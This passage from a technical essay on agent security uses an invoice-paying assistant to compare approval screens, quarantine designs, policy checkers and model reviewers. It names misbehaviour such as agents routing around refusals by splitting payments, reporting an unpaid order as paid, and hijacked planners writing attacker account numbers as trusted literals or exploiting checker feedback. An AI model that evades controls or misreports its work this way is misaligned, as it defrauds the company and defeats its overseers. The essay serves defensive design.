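| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
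| The user's instruction and a log in time order as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The fourth screen repeats the user's instruction word for word, shows the exact action, describes its combined effect in one statement, and links that statement to the recorded events behind it. Screens with more information clearly had fewer harmful approvals, but the benefit of reorganising the same information is uncertain. After adjustment, the fourth screen lowered harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, with a plausible range from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Volunteers using either screen approved seven out of 30 violations that depended on several linked steps.

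The invoice assistant's clerk mainly needs facts that the altered email can't supply. Her screen could show:

- the company's own order for 4,800 euros, and whether the goods have arrived;
- the account number that the payment program will use, next to the number on file;
- where the new number came from, in this case the supplier's email;
- earlier payments and refused requests for the same invoice.

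The runtime should fill in this screen from its records and labels, so the planner can't omit the mismatch. Refused requests matter because an agent may try another route after a refusal. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, describes this as part of how agents work. A planner that can't pay 4,800 euros to a new account might then request two payments of 2,400. A clerk who sees each request separately could easily miss the connection.

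The program that gathers the evidence can also make some of the decisions, which leaves a clerk with fewer requests to judge and more time for each. Hossain and colleagues used theirs to block suspicious actions automatically, and the share of attacked runs in which one test agent did something forbidden fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. The agent also completed 100 of 120 harmless tasks, down from 104.

### Approval fatigue

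People who approve many requests stop reading them closely, a problem that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approved 97% of its permission prompts. Most of those requests were probably safe, so the rate alone doesn't prove carelessness.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which 13.6% of the testers refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a model reviews actions in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands.

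Anthropic sells the product and was explaining its decision to make auto mode the default, so independent confirmation would help. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where a mistake couldn't harm their own files, so a clerk whose job is to check payments may be more careful. But Hossain and colleagues' volunteers probably had an easier task than a clerk would, since half the requests they saw were harmful. In Anthropic's study, as in an accounts department, nearly all requests were legitimate.

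The same data show that a tired reviewer may add little to an automated one. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so using both checks would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The two checks tended to miss the same commands, since the testers caught about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only about 5% of those it missed.

Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands got through. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. A payment to an unfamiliar account is a comparable case, and a fixed rule can identify it without a model's judgement.

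Some people avoid approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do.

Writing rules in advance doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent for a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action, another relied on a model's review, and a third wrote rules setting each of four kinds of action to "allow", "ask" or "never".

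The group with rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but its blocking rate for unwanted actions was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of the group asked to approve every action. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133 when asked. The three designs differed in several ways, so the study can't show that the rules themselves made people less careful. It does suggest that an accounts department should settle predictable cases in advance, such as by refusing any second payment for an invoice.

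The assistant also should not infer new permissions from a clerk's habit of approving requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to keep working rather than growing trust. If a program stopped asking after 20 approvals, it might be relaxing the control because the clerk had stopped reading the requests.

People may pay more attention when they approve a whole plan than when they approve each action. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, although many of those rejections may have had nothing to do with safety. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), ACE and the coding agent Devin both let users approve a whole plan. If the invoice assistant did this, the clerk would see a second payment that a steered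 planner had added. She wouldn't see the false account number, because the reader wouldn't have opened the email yet, so she would have to approve the account separately if it differed from the one on file.

The company can also measure its own clerks' attention the way Anthropic did. The runtime could occasionally show a clerk a test payment request with a false account number, record whether she refuses it, and never execute it. If she approves several, the company learns before an attacker does that her approval provides little protection.

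## What a manipulated planner can still do under each design

Suppose an attacker can make the invoice assistant's planner write any plan he likes, for instance through the description of a newly installed tool. He wants to send 4,800 euros to his own account, and he no longer needs the supplier's email to do it. What he can steal depends on which payments the planner can complete on its own.

### What each guarantee assumes

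Quarantine designs assume that the planner is honest. Costa and colleagues assume that the user's messages, the operator's instructions, the tool descriptions and the models are all trustworthy. Foerster and colleagues assume that the attacker can't reach the planner, and Dongol's proofs take the plan as given. Jing treats the agent itself as the adversary and relies on a program outside the model to constrain it.

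The two approaches limit different things. Let P be the set of actions that the planner might propose, and A the set that the runtime will carry out without another party's consent. The planner can complete an action alone only if the action belongs to both sets, P ∩ A. Quarantine keeps P small, because an honest planner that never reads the email has no reason to propose a second payment. Jing's deciding program keeps A small. Once an attacker controls the planner, P contains every call that the planner is able to write, so

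P ∩ A = A

and only the limits on A still protect the company.

For the same reason, attack success rates from the two kinds of test shouldn't be ranked together. No attack succeeded against FIDES on AgentDojo, but the attacker in that test could reach the planner only by writing tool results. Jing's tests started from a harmful action that the agent had already proposed.

Each approach also misses some dangerous actions that the other can catch. Jing points out that an action can be dangerous even if everything the agent read was trustworthy, and quarantine does nothing about such an action. His program checks only the proposed action against the rules, so it would allow a permitted payment even if a stranger's email had prompted it.

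### Five versions of the invoice assistant

In the table, the attacker fully controls the planner's output and the supplier's email but can't change the runtime, the policies or the company's register of suppliers and orders. The version with policies has two rows because the result depends on what the policy checks.

| Version | Can the planner pay the attacker's account? | Can it pay the supplier twice or too much? | What still limits the loss |
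|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Yes | Yes | The bank's own limits |
| Planner and reader, no policies | Yes | Yes | The bank's own limits |
| Planner and reader, policy on where values came from | Yes, by writing the number itself | Yes | The bank's own limits |
| Planner and reader, policy that compares the account with the register | No | Yes | The register, for the account only |
| Planner and reader, policy on sources, and a reviewer that sees the planner's text | If the reviewer agrees | If the reviewer agrees | The reviewer's judgement |
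| Planner and reader, and an independent checker that consults the register | No | No | The register, and the checker's sole control of payments |

The single agent can make any payment that the bank accepts. Adding a quarantined reader doesn't change this, because the planner still has the payment tool and can leave the reader out of its plan.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this kind of failure with three agents that each ran CaMeL on GPT-5.2, with no policies. A user asked the system to send a colleague a Slack message summarising job applicants. One agent fetched the records from a database, a coordinating agent had them summarised, and a third agent sent the message. An attack in the database did not change the first two agents' plans, but the coordinating agent included the summary in its instructions to the third agent. The third agent's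 planner then wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

Every agent in that system carried out exactly the plan its own planner had written, so each kept its control flow integrity, the property that CaMeL provides. The system as a whole still sent private data to a stranger. Peters-Gill and colleagues propose multi-CaMeL, a version in which agents send each other trusted instructions through one channel and values from tools through another, which the receiving planner can't read. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Attacks rarely succeeded against CaMeL on each agent in their tests, but a single success disproves a guarantee. Multi-CaMeL closes one route to the planner but places no new limit on a planner that an attacker has reached some other way.

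A reviewer makes the theft less certain, since the payment needs its approval. But if the reviewer works from the planner's text, the attacker chooses what it reads. The planner can describe the payment as a routine invoice from a supplier that has changed banks. Even if the runtime adds the exact account number, the reviewer can't tell whose account it is without looking it up. A human reviewer has the same problem. Jing acknowledges that when someone is present, his agent can ask that person for wider access, and that people can be persuaded.

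The independent checker looks up the order in the purchasing system and takes the supplier's bank account from the register, so the planner's description of events doesn't affect its decision. This protection would fail if the planner could edit the register or pay through a browser logged in to the bank. The checker also can't verify a genuine change of bank account by itself. A clerk has to confirm the new account by calling the supplier on a phone number the company already had.

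### Account numbers that the planner writes itself

The weakness of a policy on sources is easy to miss, because the policy does stop a false number that the reader took from an email. A steered planner can skip the reader:

```python
make_payment(account="ATTACKER-ACCOUNT", amount=4800)
```

The number is now a literal, meaning a value written directly into the program. Whether the policy stops the payment depends on how the runtime labels literals.

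Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, answer this most directly. They built their system on CaMeL's published code and wrote rules to match CaMeL's own policies. Their rules for tracing values state that "literals have trusted provenance". Their example of a payment rule is

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every point on every possible path through the plan". The rule forbids the plan from sending money if the recipient or the amount is tainted, meaning that it may come from an untrusted source. An attacker's account number written into the plan as a literal isn't tainted, so the payment passes.

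Other published designs treat such values similarly. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal language for describing agents, includes a CaMeL-style example in which the email tool accepts only a trusted subject and body. The tool accepts both values because they arrive without labels, and unlabeled values count as trusted. In FIDES, an argument written by the planner takes the label of the planner's context at that point. The runtime keeps untrusted results out of that context, so both count as trusted.

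FIDES could in principle record that a tool description came from an outsider, because the label it gives the planner's output depends partly on the label of the tool descriptions. Costa and colleagues set that second label to trusted. If a developer marked one supplier's description as untrusted, every later decision by the planner would become untrusted, and a strict integrity policy would refuse every payment. Keeping the supplier's description away from the planner would be more practical.

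If the user types an account number into her request, an honest planner copies it into the plan as a literal, so the runtime has to trust literals. The label correctly records that the number didn't come from a tool or the reader, but it doesn't establish that the number came from the user. A stricter runtime could accept a literal account number only if the same number appears in the user's request. That would stop a planner steered by a tool description, but not one steered by an email the user pasted into her request.

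None of these works tested a manipulated planner against a payment policy. Peters-Gill and colleagues' planner wrote the outside address into its program as a literal, but they had configured no policies. The argument is therefore based on the published rules for labels, and nobody has yet demonstrated the theft.

Policies on sources can also block legitimate tasks. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran AgentDojo without attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5, both CaMeL and CaMeLoT blocked six of the 16 banking tasks. Such a policy could refuse a company's legitimate payments because their details came from documents, while accepting a fraudulent payment whose details the planner wrote.

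Nikolaou and colleagues say that CaMeL's policies can block some unsafe actions even if the plan is corrupt. A policy that compares the account number with the register can do this, because the attacker's number isn't in the register, whatever its label. But the earlier example policy for the invoice assistant checked only the account against the register. It required just a trusted label for the amount, so a hostile planner could pay the supplier 48,000 euros instead of 4,800.

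The amount needs the same treatment as the account. The simplest solution is to let the planner supply neither of them:

```python
def pay_order(order_number):
    order = purchasing_records[order_number]
    if order.is_due and not order.paid:
        order.paid = True
        bank.pay(order.supplier_account, order.amount)
    else:
        ask_clerk(order_number)
```

In this simplified code, the planner can only name an order. The program takes the account and the amount from the company's records and marks the order as paid before it sends the money. This payment no longer depends on labels, though they are still useful for other purposes, such as keeping private data out of an email.

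### Checking the plan before it runs

A plan written in advance gives a developer something to inspect, even if a hostile planner wrote it. CaMeLoT converts the planner's program into a map of every path that the program could take. A model checker, which is software that searches all of those paths for one that breaks a rule, then examines the map before any tool runs. For the invoice assistant, a rule could require a request for approval before every payment:

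AG(call_make_payment ⇒ approval_called)

Nikolaou and colleagues tested rules of this kind on an assistant for a computer security team, which may disconnect a machine from the network only after certain checks and an approval. They wrote seven unsafe plans, each breaking a different rule. CaMeLoT rejected all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL rejected one. This was expected, because they had deliberately chosen rules that CaMeL's policies can't easily express. In four further tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the plans in response to requests designed to make it leave out required steps. CaMeLoT rejected those plans too.

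These tests involved careless or misled planners. A hostile planner could exploit the approval rule, which checks that the plan calls the approval tool but not that anyone agreed. The paper's example of a safe plan requests approval and later disconnects the machine without using the answer. That plan is safe only if the approval tool stops the program when the approver refuses.

CaMeLoT also sends the planner a description of the path that broke the rule, so that the planner can repair the plan. An honest planner can use this to add a missing approval, but a hostile one can use it to get around the rule. For example, if the description shows that the account number came from the reader, the hostile planner can write the number as a literal in the next version. Girrens and Wang's SPA withholds this kind of feedback from its planner.

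Checking a plan in advance can't replace comparing the account number with the register, because even in a plan that hasn't been manipulated, the number is unknown until the reader has opened the email. CaMeLoT fully reproduced 22 of 28 CaMeL policies for AgentDojo, and most of the gaps were in policies that need facts available only while the plan is running.

It can detect an omission, which is one advantage over an approval step. A rule can require every path to end either in a payment or in a message telling the user that no payment took place. A clerk who approves payments would never see a request for one the planner left out.

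### A reviewer built on the same model

One inexpensive way to try to catch a bad plan is to have the planner's own model check it. *PlanFlip* (Wang, 2026) tested this on systems each with a planner, an executor that simulated the work and a critic that compared the result with the user's goal, all running on the same model. The attacks aimed to change the planner's goal, the order of its steps, the facts it relied on or its role. Wang ran 3,479 tests on nine models, with tasks in financial reporting, medical information, coding and travel planning.

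The planners in these tests read the hostile text directly, so the results don't measure how often an attacker would reach a quarantined planner. They are relevant here because they show what a reviewer does with the resulting plan.

With GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, the critic accepted at least 95% of attacked plans as consistent with the user's goal. Wang then asked DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B to score how well 200 attacked plans from these systems matched the goal, on a scale from 0 to 1. Normal plans scored 1.00, but attacked plans that the critic had accepted scored 0.80 for GPT-4o and 0.68 for Llama. Wang concludes that the critic misses manipulated plans because it uses the same model as the planner and so has the same weaknesses.

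He proposes two further checks. One uses the planner's own model to compare each step with the user's goal. The other asks a model from a different family to write its own plan for the same goal and raises an alarm if the two plans differ too much. According to the paper's text, the check on the same model detected 0% to 25% of attacks on the two models with the blind spot, and the different planner detected 71% to 100%. The full results in the paper's appendix give wider ranges:

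| Planner's model | What the attack aimed to change | Detected by the same model | Detected by comparison with a different planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | The goal | 59% | 43% |
| | The order of steps | 75% | 89% |
| | The facts | 12% | 79% |
| | The planner's role | 25% | 71% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | The goal | 18% | 80% |
| | The order of steps | 7% | 95% |
| | The facts | 2% | 100% |
| | The planner's role | 23% | 100% |

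The same-model check detected between 2% and 75% of attacks, and the different planner detected between 43% and 100%. On average, the different planner detected more attacks (71% against 43% for GPT-4o, and 94% against 13% for Llama), but it detected fewer of the attacks that aimed to change GPT-4o's goal.

The detection rates may also include many false alarms. Two models often write different plans for the same task, and Wang doesn't report how often the comparison would flag a plan that nobody had attacked. With DeepSeek-R1 as the planner, the comparison flagged every attacked run, although the attacks hadn't changed any step of the plans. An invoice assistant with such a checker would send almost every payment to the clerk.

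It is also unclear whether the attacks were detected because the second planner was a different model. Unlike the attacked planner, it never received the hostile text. A second copy of GPT-4o working only from the user's request might have detected the attacks equally well, but Wang didn't test this. Two other results count against his explanation. Llama-3.3-70B, as one of the two scoring models, detected the changes in plans from the Llama system. When Llama critiqued its own plans, it detected 30% to 100% of attacks according to the appendix, although the text gives the figure as zero.

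Wang also claims that more capable models are more vulnerable, because GPT-5 had the highest attack success rate, 68%. But Wang counts an attack as successful when the critic reports a problem with the plan, so the 68% could mean that GPT-5 was better at noticing attacks when it acted as the critic. It also reported a problem with 52% of its travel plans when there had been no attack.

*PlanFlip* is a preprint from July 2026, but none of its nine models is newer than August 2025. The evidence for the blind spot comes from GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, which both date from 2024. The study gives a company reason to test a same-model reviewer before relying on it. It does not establish how often a current model would miss its own bad plans, or that a model from another company would be enough to catch them.

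### What shared failures cost

A simple formula shows why the overlap between two parties' failures matters. Suppose the planner and the checker each fail in a share p of attacks. A share b of those failures has a common cause that defeats both parties at once, such as a hostile text that both of them read. The chance that both fail is then

P = bp + ((1 − b)p)²

The first term covers failures with a common cause, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. The table's last column shows P/p, the chance that the checker fails given that the planner has failed. All the figures are illustrative and use p = 0.10.

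| Shared part, b | Chance that both fail, P | Chance that the checker fails once the planner has |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 0.0181 | 18.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.0525 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 0.10 | 100% |

If the failures are independent, adding the checker cuts the risk by 90%. If half of them have a common cause, it cuts the risk by a little less than half. The last column is more relevant when an attacker already controls the planner. If b is 0.5, a checker that fails in only 10% of attacks overall would then let through more than half of the bad payments.

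Reducing the overlap can help more than making each party more reliable. With b at 0.5, halving both failure rates to 0.05 lowers P from 0.0525 to 0.0256. Keeping the original failure rates and reducing b to 0.1 lowers it to 0.0181. The company might therefore benefit more from giving its reviewer a different source of information than from buying a stronger model for both roles.

The formula treats attacks as random events, but an attacker who can experiment will look for texts that defeat both parties. The shared part could then be larger in a real attack than in a company's own tests. Several things could increase it in the invoice assistant:

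- The reviewer and the planner run on the same model.
- Both of them read the supplier's email.
- The reviewer reads an explanation that the planner wrote.
- One developer wrote the instructions for both.

A clerk who takes the account number from the email isn't independent of the assistant either. In Anthropic's study, human testers tended to miss the same dangerous commands as the automatic reviewer. A short program that compares an account number with the register has little in common with a language model, since persuasive wording in an email can't change its result.

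### Reviewing a design with a hostile planner in mind

These arguments suggest a way to review an agent before deployment without predicting how an attacker might reach the planner.

1. List everything the planner can use, including other agents, stored passwords and programs in which someone is already logged in.
2. Assume that the attacker writes every plan, every argument and every explanation that the planner gives to a reviewer.
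3. Find the worst outcome that the planner can complete without another party's consent.
4. Remove the authority that makes this possible if the assistant doesn't need it. Otherwise, divide it by requiring a checker that gets its facts from a source the planner can't change.
5. Look for anything that could make the planner and the checker fail together.
6. Repeat the search until the company could afford the worst outcome that remains.

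The table shows what this might produce for the invoice assistant, assuming it starts with a general payment tool and permission to update supplier records.

| What the hostile planner can do alone | Change to the design |
|---|---|
| Pay any amount to the attacker | The planner names an order, and a separate program takes the account and amount from the company's records |
| Put the attacker's account on file, then pay a real order | Remove the assistant's permission to edit the register, and have a clerk confirm every change by phone |
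| Pay the same order twice | The payment program marks an order as paid before it sends the money |
| Pass private information to a supplier in the payment reference | The payment program writes the reference from the order number |
| Pay an order weeks before it is due | The payment program refuses early payments |
| Leave an order unpaid and tell the user that it was paid | The runtime reports payments from the bank's records and sends the clerk a daily list of overdue orders |

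The order of the changes matters. If the company first restricts payments to accounts on file but still lets the assistant edit the register, the attacker needs only one extra step, which is to get the planner to add the attacker's account. A search for the worst remaining outcome should reveal this immediately, because the planner can still pay the attacker without help.

The company should also check how a hostile planner could misuse the new controls. For example, it could send the clerk 200 requests in an afternoon, and she might approve a harmful one without reading it. The runtime can limit the number of requests the assistant makes and group those about the same supplier.

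Some harm will remain because it consists entirely of actions the assistant is allowed to take. Suppose ten orders are due on the same day and the company's account can cover only six. A dishonest supplier who has manipulated the planner could have his own order paid first and leave a more important supplier waiting. The order is real, his account is on file and the amount is right, so a careful clerk would approve the payment, as would a checker that examines one payment at a time. Quarantine doesn't prevent this because the attacker has already reached the planner.

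Adding another approver wouldn't help unless that person also decided which orders should come first. The company can take that choice away from the planner with a fixed rule, such as paying the oldest order first. If the choice needs judgement, someone has to review the assistant's payments over several weeks and, if one supplier is always paid before the others, ask why.
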